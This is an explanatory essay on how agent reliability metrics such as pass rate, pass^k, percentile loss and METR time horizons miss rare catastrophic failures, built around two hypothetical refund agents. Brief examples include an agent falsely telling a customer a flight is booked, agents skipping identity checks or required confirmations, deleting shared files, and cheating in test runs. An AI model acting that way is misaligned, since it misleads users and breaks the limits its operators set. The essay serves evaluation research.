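# Reliability Metrics for AI Agents That Miss Rare Catastrophic Failures

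## What a reliability metric reports, and two agents to test it on

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions such as looking up records, calling other programs, sending messages or moving money. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and manage databases, and they want to know how reliable an agent is before giving it such work. Reliability is usually reported as a test score, most often the share of tasks the agent completed. This score measures how often the agent fails but not how much harm each failure does. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a success rate cannot distinguish a harmless formatting error from the deletion of a user's files. Some agents do nearly all of their harm in a handful of failures, so they can have an excellent success rate and still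 be ruinous to use.

### Runs, scorers and losses

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines terms for such tests. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. A run, or "trial" in the guide, is one attempt at a task, from the instruction to the final state. Because a model's output varies between runs, testers usually repeat each task several times. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools and makes some decisions for it, so a test of an agent always tests both the model and the scaffold.

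The scorer, which may be a program, another model or a person, gives each run a score. A good scorer checks more than the agent's own account, because a flight-booking agent can tell the customer that the flight is booked when the airline's database holds no reservation. Anthropic's example scorer for a refund task checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, that the refund was at most 100 dollars and that the ticket is closed, and a language model grades the agent's manner towards the customer. The tester can require every check to pass, set a threshold for a weighted total, or combine the two. Under any of these rules, refunds of 101 dollars and a million dollars fail the same check and lose the same number of points.

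Scorers also miss any failure that nobody wrote a check for. For this reason, Lia and Dipta (2026) graded every run twice in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*. The original scorer checked the final state, and a second program searched the databases, the agent's call log and the agent's messages for seven kinds of failure, including irreversible effects outside the scope of the task. A run could pass the original scorer and still be flagged by the second program.

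The scorer assigns each run a score. The run's loss is the harm or cost it caused, on a numerical scale where zero means none. The losses from many runs form a distribution, in which most are typically zero, some are small and a few may be very large. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, described such a distribution as a list of things that can go wrong, each with its probability and its damage. Sorting the list by damage produces a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. They held that the whole curve is the risk, because "a single number is not a big enough concept" to convey it.

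A reliability metric is a rule that produces a single number anyway. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several rules for the costs that a system incurs step by step, and three of them carry over easily to n runs with losses L₁ to Lₙ:

- average loss = (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ) / n
- failure rate = (number of runs with a loss above zero) / n
- largest loss = the maximum of L₁, …, Lₙ

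If the scorer passes exactly the runs with no loss, the pass rate is one minus the failure rate. All three rules use the same list of losses, but they can rank two agents in opposite orders.

### Two refund agents

A hypothetical retailer receives 10,000 refund requests a day and can give them to either of two agents. Agent A asks a person to confirm any unusual payment. Sometimes nobody replies in time, so 500 of the 10,000 tasks end unfinished, and staff complete them at a cost of $10 each. Agent B never asks for confirmation and fails on only 300 tasks. Of those failures, 299 cost $10 each, and in the other the agent pays out $1,000,000 that nobody can recover.

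| Per 10,000 tasks | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without loss | 9,500 | 9,700 |
| Runs that lose 10 dollars | 500 | 299 |
| Runs that lose 1,000,000 dollars | 0 | 1 |
| Pass rate | 95% | 97% |
| Total loss | 5,000 dollars | 1,002,990 dollars |
| Average loss per task | 0.50 dollars | about 100.30 dollars |
| Largest loss | 10 dollars | 1,000,000 dollars |

B has the better pass rate, but its average loss is about two hundred times the other agent's, and one run in 10,000 accounts for 99.7 percent of that loss. The figures for B are long-run averages. Each task has a 1 in 10,000 chance of the large payment, so at 10,000 tasks a day the retailer makes one such payment a day on average, with none on some days and two or more on others.

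The tail is the small fraction of runs with the largest losses, and B's million-dollar payment is at its extreme end. The payment is also a catastrophic failure, meaning a run whose loss is so large or irreversible that many ordinary successes cannot make up for it. If every refund completed without help saves the retailer 10 dollars, B's 9,700 successes save 97,000 dollars for each million it loses, and more work at that rate would never recover the loss.

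*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) defines catastrophe differently, placing the threshold between a baseline value V₀ and a lower value V₁ that the paper calls "orthogonal". Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if V ≤ V₀ − η(V₀ − V₁). At η = 0, any performance at or below the baseline qualifies, and at η = 1, performance must fall to V₁ or lower. This assessment is made in advance and relative to a baseline, whereas a catastrophic failure in the refund example is a single run with a monetary cost. The refund definition is more convenient for examining how a metric treats one very bad event.

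Rabanser and colleagues make a similar comparison between two imagined file-management agents that both complete 80 percent of their tasks. The first sometimes misnames a folder, which takes seconds to fix. The second has twice permanently deleted shared documents and once overwrote a configuration file that engineers needed hours to rebuild. In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton researchers made the general point to the US standards agency NIST that engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power may prefer a system with frequent harmless faults to one with rare disastrous ones.

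Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, regard agents broadly like B, whose failures are mostly benign but sometimes catastrophic, as common. Rabanser and colleagues found a milder pattern on τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers. Recent models broke the rules less often than older ones, severe violations were rare, and the most frequent violations were wrong charges or refunds. These findings don't establish how often a deployed agent makes a ruinous payment, so the 1 in 10,000 figure is an assumption.

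Agent A's record also depends on what counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues would count a system as behaving reliably when it notices that its reasoning lacks support and passes the case to a person. A scorer built on that principle could pass most or all of A's 500 unfinished tasks and raise its pass rate from 95 percent towards 100, without any change in what A does. Pan and colleagues ask that every reliability claim come with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and the evidence for it. Rabanser and colleagues think the definition and the conditions remain unsettled for agents, because an agent can reach a correct outcome by unsafe steps and nobody can list in advance all the web pages, tools and instructions it will meet. The refund example avoids this difficulty by fixing the losses in dollars from the start.

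### Blind by definition and blind by sampling

A metric is tail-blind if its value does not change when the losses in the tail grow. If refund agent B's one large loss rises from a million dollars to a billion and nothing else changes, the pass rate stays at 97 percent. Any other figure computed only from passes and failures also stays the same, including pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of the same task. But the average loss rises from about 100 dollars per task to about 100,000.

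The formula for the pass rate ignores the size of tail losses, so more data cannot make the pass rate reflect them. A tester who watched B handle every refund for ten years would get a very precise estimate of its 97 percent pass rate.

Blindness by sampling occurs when the formula would respond to a large loss, but the test has too few runs to be likely to include one. If agent B is tested on 1,000 runs, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million-dollar payment, about nine in ten such tests include no payment. The average loss in those tests is about 0.30 dollars, below A's 0.50, so B looks cheaper as well as more successful. In nearly all the remaining tests, the payment occurs once and the measured average is about 1,000 dollars, roughly ten times the true average of 100.30.

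The average loss, the largest loss, and expected shortfall (the average loss over a stated worst fraction of runs) miss rare catastrophic failures only in this second way. All three depend on the tail of the loss distribution, so they need a test that includes runs from it.

Deployment makes the shortage of data worse because a system soon handles far more inputs than it was tested on. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that developers may evaluate a system on thousands or even millions of inputs before release, and that it may then receive billions. A failure that occurs once in ten million inputs would probably not appear in a million-input evaluation, but it would occur about a hundred times in the first billion inputs after release.

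Even a large test can miss failures if it draws its runs from the wrong conditions. Lia and Dipta took tasks from an existing benchmark and added ordinary hazards, such as a message in which someone other than the user asks for a different payment, or a tool that returns an error without showing whether the transaction went through. They kept each task's instruction and correct result the same. The average pass rate across 16 models fell from 69.5 to 31.3 percent, and the pass rate of Claude Fable 5.1, one of the strongest, fell from 96.6 to 56.0 percent. Repeating the original tasks would not have uncovered this problem, no matter how many times they were run. The pass rates measure how many failures the hazards cause, but not how severe each failure is.

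Kaplan and Garrick addressed an older form of this worry. Critics of a large American study of reactor accidents had objected that no list of accidents is ever complete, and said they feared the ones nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a category for everything else and asking what probability it deserves, given that nothing in it has happened yet. The same question arises when a test produces no catastrophes, and using the observed average sets their probability to zero.

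Fixing blindness by definition requires a different formula, while fixing blindness by sampling requires more runs, better-chosen runs or some inference beyond the existing runs. A company that runs ten times as many tests but still reports a pass rate has not fixed the first defect, and one that switches to average loss but estimates it from 200 runs has not fixed the second.

Even a metric with neither defect can leave out a lot. An agent that lost exactly 100.30 dollars on every task would have the same average loss as B. Its owner would notice within the hour and switch it off, whereas B can work for a day or more without any sign of trouble. Kaplan and Garrick rejected defining risk as probability times consequence because that equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance.

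### Putting losses on one scale

Refunds are a convenient example because the losses are already in dollars, unlike most harms. According to TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, the possible consequences of an accident include material damage, ecological damage, injuries and deaths, and engineers often express them all in money, so that expected damage is measured in euros per year. An agent can also expose a customer's medical history or lose the only copy of a family's photographs. Neither harm has a market price, and no amount of money can restore the photographs.

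One solution is to keep the kinds of harm separate. Kaplan and Garrick allowed for this by replacing the curve with a surface, which gives the probability that, say, deaths exceed one level while property damage exceeds another. This preserves the information but doesn't always produce a clear ranking. If one agent leaks more records and the other loses more money, we have to decide how many dollars a leaked record is worth before we can call either agent safer overall.

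Another approach is to grade failures. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates agent failures by how far the harm could spread, whether anyone can undo it, how much autonomy the agent had and how easily someone could have detected the problem in time. The paper describes its ratings as illustrative judgements without empirical validation. Rabanser and colleagues score low-severity violations at 0.25, medium-severity ones at 0.5 and high-severity ones at 1.0.

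The severity weights can decide which agent looks safer. Suppose a tester grades every 10-dollar failure as low (0.25) and the million-dollar payment as high (1.0). Per 10,000 tasks, agent A then collects 500 × 0.25 = 125 points of harm and agent B collects 299 × 0.25 + 1 = 75.75, so B looks safer. On this scale one catastrophe counts as much as four small failures, but in dollars it equals 100,000 of them. A billion-dollar payment would still score 1.0, so the average score cannot reflect harm beyond the top grade, although the average dollar loss can. However, Rabanser and colleagues designed the weights for violations of explicit rules, and an unfinished refund may violate none. They also describe their choice of metrics as subjective, and they keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with the other dimensions would hide the tail.

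Grading severity by money also requires judgement. *MIL-STD-882E*, the US Defense Department's standard for system safety, describes its severity grades partly by dollar amounts, and its list of changes includes higher amounts. An accident of a given cost could therefore drop to a lower grade just because the standard was revised.

Some runs break a rule but do no damage. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller turns out to be the real customer, and the agent changes the booking correctly, so the run has a loss of zero when judged by its outcome. But the same shortcut would have let in anyone who guessed the reference. The people who set the scale have to decide whether that exposure should count as a loss, and how large a one.

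## Pass rates, single and repeated

Most agent benchmarks record only whether each run passed or failed, which avoids having to put losses on a scale. A successful run scores 1, any other run scores 0, and the pass rate is the average of these scores. Some testers run each task once, while others combine several runs of the same task to see how consistently the agent succeeds. Repeated runs reveal unreliability that a single run can't show, but they don't measure how severe each failure is.

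### One success in k runs, or k successes

Suppose an agent has probability p of succeeding at a task on each run, and the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of another. The probability that all k runs succeed is then pᵏ, and the probability that all k fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. Averaging over the tasks in a benchmark gives three metrics:

- pass rate = average of p
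- pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- pass^k = average of pᵏ

When k = 1, the pass rate, pass@k and pass^k are equal, which is why researchers often call the pass rate pass@1. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. An agent with an 80 percent chance of passing each task has a pass@8 above 99.99 percent and a pass^8 of 16.8 percent.

Researchers first used pass@k for code generation, where a computer can test many candidate programs and keep one that works. A customer service agent gets one attempt at each request, and nobody can discard its failures. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn et al., 2024) therefore proposed pass^k as a measure of reliability. In this benchmark, a language model plays a customer with instructions hidden from the agent. The agent talks to the customer, uses tools that read or change a company's database, and must follow a written policy. A run scores 1 if the final database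 matches the single correct result and the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed. The conversation varies between runs of the same request.

GPT-4o, the best model tested, succeeded in 61.2 percent of runs on the 115 retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25 percent. If eight customers made the same request, the chance that at least one would get a wrong result was more than 75 percent, averaged across tasks.

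The metric is still in use. *CAST* (2026), a method for training agents that call tools, uses pass^k on τ-bench and on τ-trait, an extension that varies the simulated customer's personality and adds telecom and telehealth tasks. Other researchers still rely mainly on single runs. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) uses pass@1 as its main measure of success on τ²-bench, a related benchmark in which the simulated customer can also use tools. On its page of findings about agent reliability, Princeton University describes the gap between pass@k and pass^k as substantial for every model.

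### Estimating pass^k

Testers don't know p, so they have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If c of n runs of a task succeed, Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k for that task as

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes, and it is zero when c is smaller than k. They then average the result over tasks. Their estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averaged in the same way.

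For large k, the estimate for a single task is very unstable. Suppose 8 of 10 runs succeed and the tester wants pass^8. Only one of the 45 ways to choose eight runs out of ten leaves out both failures, so the estimate is 1/45, or 2.2 percent. Raising the observed success rate of 0.8 to the eighth power gives 16.8 percent instead. The estimate would be zero with seven successes, 20 percent with nine, and 100 percent with ten.

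Yao and colleagues' formula nevertheless gives the right answer on average. If the true p is 0.8, the estimates from many separate ten-run tests average 0.8^8, or 16.8 percent. The simpler method of raising each observed success rate to the eighth power averages about 28.7 percent, because lucky results raise the estimate more than unlucky ones lower it. But the unbiased formula is noisy. Its standard deviation is about 30 percentage points for one such task, so a pass^8 figure from a handful of tasks with ten runs each means little. Averaging over 115 such tasks reduces the standard deviation to about 3 points.

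Pass^k also depends on how much tasks differ in difficulty. If an agent always succeeds at half of the tasks and has a 90 percent chance on each of the others, its pass rate is 95 percent. Its pass^8 is the average of 1 and 0.9⁸, or 71.5 percent, whereas 0.95⁸ is only 66.3 percent. An agent that always succeeds at 95 percent of the tasks and never at the rest has the same pass rate but a pass^8 of 95 percent. Raising the overall pass rate to the power k therefore gives only a lower limit on pass^k.

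If GPT-4o had had a 61.2 percent chance of success on every retail task, its pass^8 would have been about 2 percent. The measured value was more than ten times as high, so the model's chance of success must have varied widely from task to task.

### Longer tasks and independent failures

The tasks in τ-bench would take a person only minutes. To study longer ones, Khanal, Tao and Zhou built 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing (*Beyond pass@1*, 2026). They sorted the tasks by how long a person would need: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, or more than 2 hours. They ran each of ten open-weight models on every task three times under each of two scaffolds, completing 23,392 runs.

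Under the simpler scaffold, the average pass rate was 76.3 percent on the shortest tasks and 59.8, 50.5 and 52.1 percent on the three successively longer groups. Performance on short tasks was sometimes a poor guide to performance on long ones. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B both passed about 75 percent of runs on the shortest tasks, but on the longest ones Qwen passed 34.3 percent and Llama 54.5 percent. Scores fell by about half in software engineering but hardly at all in document processing, where a job that takes a person most of an hour may need only four to eight tool calls.

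Khanal and colleagues also say that they tested whether pass^k equals pᵏ, as it should for a single task if runs are independent, and found systematic violations. But their analysis tests whether the steps within one run fail independently, not whether separate runs do. They treat a task of 30 minutes to 2 hours as roughly four short tasks in a row, so a model that passes short tasks with probability p should pass the long one with probability p⁴. By this calculation, Qwen3 30B should have passed 33.0 percent of its runs on these tasks, but it passed 22.2 percent. From such cases they conclude that success declines faster than it would if errors were independent.

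The full results don't support this conclusion well. By the same calculation, eight of the ten models had higher pass rates than the predicted p⁴ on tasks of this length. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model passed 62.6 percent of its runs, compared with a predicted 29.5 percent.

The proposed explanation is also doubtful. Khanal and colleagues suggest that a confused agent tends to stay confused, so errors cluster and error-free runs become rarer. But for a given error rate per step, clustering makes error-free runs more common. If two steps each fail 10 percent of the time, both succeed 81 percent of the time when they fail independently and 90 percent of the time when they always fail together. Where a model does decline faster than predicted, the reason may be that the individual steps in long tasks are harder.

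Whether repeated runs of the same task fail independently is still an open question. In a trial by Khanal and colleagues, three models on free accounts used up their daily quota after finishing the short tasks and before reaching the long ones, which inflated their apparent pass rates by up to 15 percent. A quota like this, or an outage, can make many runs fail for the same reason, and the formula pᵏ does not account for such shared failures.

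### Partial credit and consistency

Some researchers supplement pass and fail with partial credit. Khanal and colleagues divide each task into three to six subtasks with weights that add up to 1, and a run's score is the total weight of the subtasks it completes. This distinguishes an agent that nearly finishes a task from one that barely starts, but the score reflects little of the damage an agent does. In one of their software tasks, the agent has to speed up a slow database query, and keeping the data intact is worth 0.20. An agent that completes all the other subtasks scores 0.80 whether it corrupts one record or all of them.

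*AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues at PayPal, 2026) combines pass^k with partial credit and a label for each failure, such as "wrong parameters" or "missing confirmation". The team also saves the state of a run at several intermediate points and starts new runs from each one, eight by default. At the weakest point they found in five tasks, the estimated chance of finishing was 0.375, even though nobody had interfered with the agent. They argue that pass^k alone cannot measure this kind of fragility, and their method helps locate where an agent goes wrong. But the estimate at each point is a pass rate, so it doesn't measure the size of a loss. The labels record only the kind of mistake, so a tester would still have to find out how much harm it did.

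Rabanser and colleagues wanted to measure consistency separately from success. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², and they average this over tasks. The expression equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), where p(1 − p) is the variance of a result that is either 0 or 1. The score is 0 if the agent succeeds half of the time, and 1 if every run ends the same way. An airline agent that approves the same refund request in three of five runs scores 0.04. (In an earlier preprint they had in effect divided the variance by itself, which gave every task with mixed results the same score, until other researchers pointed out the mistake.)

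An agent that fails every run also scores 1, because the measure is meant to capture consistency and the agent's results never vary. Two agents that each succeed 60 percent of the time can score very differently. An agent that always succeeds at the same tasks and always fails at the rest scores 1, while an agent with a 60 percent chance on every task scores 0.04. Only the first agent's owner can learn which tasks to keep away from it.

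The consistency score is useful only alongside the pass rate, because an agent that fails a task every time gets a perfect score. Rabanser and colleagues found that some models were more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they failed them reliably. The researchers also left out 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, in which another team had found errors. This raised accuracy for every model but did not always raise consistency. A wrong answer key can make a good agent fail a task every time, which helps explain this result.

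A measure in *Beyond pass@1* has a similar property. Khanal and colleagues divide the variance of results on longer tasks by the variance on shorter ones. The four best models had ratios between 2.37 and 2.60, while the weakest had 0.26 because it failed almost all the longer tasks. They call a high ratio a sign of capability. Most of this pattern follows from the pass rates. Qwen3 32B passed 72.7 percent of its runs on shorter tasks and 48.8 percent on longer ones. Applying p(1 − p) to each rate and dividing the results gives 1.26, the published figure. For MiniMax M2.5, the same calculation gives 2.44, against a published 2.60.

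### Why repetition does not reveal the size of a loss

The argument that these metrics miss catastrophic failures has three premises:

- The scorer gives every failed run the same score, whatever its loss.
- The metric depends only on those scores.
- Making a failed run more costly leaves it a failed run, so its score stays at 0.

The pass rate, pass@k, pass^k and outcome consistency therefore stay the same however large the losses from failed runs become, which makes them tail-blind by definition.

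The first premise describes how τ-bench and similar benchmarks work. Yao and colleagues examined 36 failed runs by GPT-4o and found agents that had given the customer wrong information, changed an order incorrectly or dealt with only part of a request. A missing tracking number and an exchange of the wrong item both scored 0. The second premise follows from the formulas, and the third holds for any failure that the scorer has caught.

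Tail-blindness alone doesn't make a ranking wrong. If the agent that fails less often also fails less badly, the pass rate will put the two agents in the right order. The refund agents from the previous section are a case where it doesn't, because A's failures are all cheap and B's rarer ones include the million-dollar payment. Assuming that each agent has the same chance of success on every request, the metrics come out as follows:

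| Metric | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 95% | 97% |
| pass^8 | 66.3% | 78.4% |
| pass^100 | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.81 | 0.88 |

B scores higher than A in every comparison, although its average loss is about two hundred times as large. Its relative advantage grows as more successes in a row are required, from about 1.2 times A's score on pass^8 to about eight times on pass^100. This is because pass^k falls as failures become more frequent, and A's cheap failures are more frequent than all of B's failures together. B's million-dollar payments lower its pass^8 by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

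The scorer could fail any run that contains a harmful action, which would fix a real weakness in the pass rate. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent in τ-bench can process a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy forbids, and still score 1 because the final database is correct. They also found that removing the policy from GPT-4o's instructions lowered its retail pass rate only from 61.2 to 56.8 percent, so most of its successes seem not to have depended on reading the rules. A check for confirmation would turn some of these passes into failures.

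However, the harm would then have the same weight as any other failure, such as an unfinished refund. The figures for B already count the million-dollar payment, the most expensive event in the record, as a failure. If the scorer had missed it, B's pass rate would have been 97.01 percent instead of 97, and its pass^8 would still round to 78.4 percent.

A stricter reply is to report a separate pass rate that counts only catastrophic failures as failures. On this measure A scores 100 percent and B 99.99 percent, so the ranking is correct. Repetition also becomes informative, because B's chance of handling a day's 10,000 requests without a catastrophic payment is 0.9999 to the power 10,000, or about 37 percent. The tester must decide beforehand which failures count as catastrophic, and the pass rate still ignores how much each one costs. B's catastrophic payment is also so rare that only a very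 large test would be likely to show the difference.

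## Percentiles and success thresholds

An operator can also choose a percentage in advance and report the level that an agent meets at that percentage. People may describe either of two different kinds of figure as "99 percent reliability". The first is a percentile of loss or delay, which gives the amount that a chosen share of runs stay within. For example, 99 percent of runs lose no more than 10 dollars, or 99 percent of requests get an answer within two seconds. The second is a success threshold, which gives the tasks that an agent can do at a chosen success rate. The best-known example is the time horizon, the length of task at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed at a given rate, with length measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, publishes time horizons for success rates of 50 and 80 percent.

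### Percentile loss

For a loss L and a percentage α, the percentile loss is the smallest amount x for which

P(L ≤ x) ≥ α

In a test of n runs, the tester sorts the losses from smallest to largest and takes the one at position αn, rounded up. Banks call this percentile "value at risk", and engineers who run online services do the same calculation for response times.

The 99th percentile loss is measured in dollars, but it does not depend on how large the losses above it are. It is the smallest amount that covers 99 percent of runs. Suppose that amount is q, and change every loss above q to some other amount above q. The share of runs at or below q stays the same, and so does the share at or below any smaller amount. The 99th percentile is therefore still q, whether the losses above it exceed it by one dollar or by a factor of a billion.

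The two refund agents from the earlier example have these percentile losses:

| Percentile | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 95th | 0 dollars | 0 dollars |
| 96th | 10 dollars | 0 dollars |
| 99th | 10 dollars | 10 dollars |
| 99.99th | 10 dollars | 10 dollars |
| 99.995th | 10 dollars | 1,000,000 dollars |

B looks better at the 96th percentile, and the agents look the same at the 99th. Only percentiles above the 99.99th show B's million-dollar payment, because B loses 10 dollars or less in exactly 9,999 of every 10,000 runs.

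Higher percentiles are harder to estimate. In a day of 10,000 requests, the 99.99th percentile is the second-largest loss. For B, that is 10 dollars on days with at most one large payment and a million dollars on the about 26 percent of days with two or more. A lower percentile misses the large payments by definition, and estimating a higher one takes enough runs to include several of them.

Percentiles are easier to justify for delays than for losses. A service can abandon any request after 30 seconds, so its operator knows the longest that the slowest 1 percent can take. A refund agent's losses have no limit unless someone caps the amount it can pay out.

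### Adding losses together

A risk measure is subadditive if the risk it assigns to two activities together never exceeds the sum of the risks it assigns to each. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) lists subadditivity among its requirements for a sound measure, and percentile loss is not subadditive.

Suppose two independent agents each have a 0.9 percent chance of losing a million dollars in a day and otherwise lose nothing. Each agent loses nothing on 99.1 percent of days, so its 99th percentile loss is zero. The chance that neither loses anything is 0.991², or 98.2 percent. That is less than 99 percent, so the 99th percentile of their combined loss is a million dollars, even though their separate 99th percentiles add up to zero. Average losses do add up, at 9,000 dollars a day for each agent and 18,000 for the pair.

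A company that limits each agent's 99th percentile loss could approve both of these agents and still face a combined 99th percentile loss of a million dollars. It could also bring one risky operation under the limit by dividing the work between two agents, without changing the total risk. Expected shortfall, which bank regulators now prefer to value at risk for trading losses, is subadditive, meaning the combined figure is never more than the sum of the separate ones.

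The same problem arises when one agent does many runs. B's 99th percentile loss is 10 dollars per run, and multiplying that by 10,000 runs a day gives 100,000 dollars. But B makes four or more large payments on about 1.9 percent of days, so the 99th percentile of its daily loss is just over 4 million dollars. For A, the daily figure is about 5,500 dollars. Reporting losses by day instead of by run clearly separates the two agents, although it still doesn't show how much B loses on the worst 1 percent of days.

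### How METR fits a time horizon

An agent's time horizon does not take losses into account. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines p(t) as the agent's chance of success on a task drawn at random from those that take a person time t, and assumes that p(t) falls as t grows. The horizon at success rate q is the length t at which p(t) = q. It measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent takes, and an agent may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

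METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29 percent of the tasks have no valid human time, so METR uses an expert's estimate instead. An agent attempts each task several times. A program marks each run as a pass or a fail, and METR reviews suspicious runs for cheating. How METR scores cheating can also change an agent's time horizon.

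For each agent, METR fits a curve with two parameters, which one can write as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50 percent horizon, because p(h) = 1/2, and β controls how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

If β = 1, the 80 percent horizon is 1/4 as long as the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon is 1/99 as long.

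A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks as long as its 50 percent horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks it always completed could depend on it for those, but the horizon alone doesn't identify them.

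### The 80 percent figure

The 80 percent horizon is closer to what most users need, but the data constrain it weakly. In a note on the limits of its method, METR explains that it derives both horizons from the same two-parameter curve. Results on very hard tasks can therefore shift the 80 percent figure, and results on very easy tasks can shift the 50 percent figure.

METR showed how strong this effect is by altering the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. When METR refitted the curve, the 80 percent horizon almost doubled to more than two hours, but the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten it. A flatter curve reaches 80 percent at shorter tasks and, for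 a model near the limit of the suite, 50 percent at longer ones.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file as of 6 October 2026, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

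The 50 percent horizon doubled between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, while the 80 percent horizon rose by four minutes. The intervals are too wide for either comparison to be secure. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few that could show the limits of its abilities. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

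Horizon estimates also change when the model hasn't. In December 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes for that model. METR has since enlarged the suite and corrected a mistake in the fitting, and the figure is now 49 minutes, although the 50 percent horizon has hardly changed. Other models' 50 percent horizons changed much more when METR (2026) switched to the larger suite, with the estimate rising by 55 percent for GPT-5 and falling by 35 and 57 percent for two versions of GPT-4.

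METR tried about a dozen other reasonable curves and found that, for recent models, they lowered the 50 percent horizon by up to 35 percent and raised the 80 percent horizon by up to 100 percent. Errors in the human times probably also make the 80 percent horizon too low. METR roughly estimates that correcting them would raise it by about 20 percent, though the increase could be anywhere from 0 to 50 percent.

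A Bayesian reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, concluded the opposite, that METR's 80 percent horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so the reanalysis distinguishes success on a task of typical difficulty from the average success rate over all tasks of that length. Hard tasks pull the average down. Based on that average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 percent horizon is 0.8 minutes, compared with the roughly 15 minutes METR reported.

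People who work with METR replied that its curve already comes close to the average definition, because METR fits it to every run on every task. The researcher who did the reanalysis conceded that METR's method does not measure the typical case, but doubted that it captured the average either. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model, also using the average definition, and obtained 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. He suspected that the two results differed because some tasks have only estimated human times, and the reanalysis treats errors in those estimates as real variation in difficulty. If so, the tenfold claim is too strong. Still, from largely the same data, one careful analysis put the 80 percent horizon at about a tenth of METR's figure and another put it at about twice that figure.

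Nguyen and Fithian question the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They replaced the straight line in METR's model with a flexible curve shared by all the AI models, which improved predictions on held-out data. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks at either end of that range were about equally hard for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Many 80 percent horizons have fallen in or near the flat region, where a small change in success rate can produce a large change in the reported horizon.

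### Extrapolating to 99 percent

According to METR, tasks where reliability is critical and errors are hard to check may need a success rate of at least 98 percent, rather than 80 percent, before automation is worthwhile. METR publishes no time horizon at that level, so several researchers have tried to calculate one from the shape of the curve relating success rate to task length.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest model. An agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time that a task contains, so its success rate declines exponentially, like a radioactive substance with a half-life of h:

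p(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The horizon at success rate q is therefore t = h × ln(q) / ln(0.5), where h is the 50 percent horizon. For q = 0.99, t is 0.0145h, so the 99 percent horizon is about 1/69 of the 50 percent horizon (Ord rounds this to 1/70). An agent with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours would have a 99 percent horizon of about 10 minutes. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, divides the horizon by roughly ten.

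The reasoning is the same as in Khanal and colleagues' calculation for long tasks, which treats a task as a chain of steps that must all succeed. Under the model, time horizons can also be read as percentiles of how far an agent gets through a task before failing. The 50 percent horizon is the median distance, and the 99 percent horizon is the distance that all but the worst 1 percent of attempts exceed. These percentiles don't measure the consequences of a failure.

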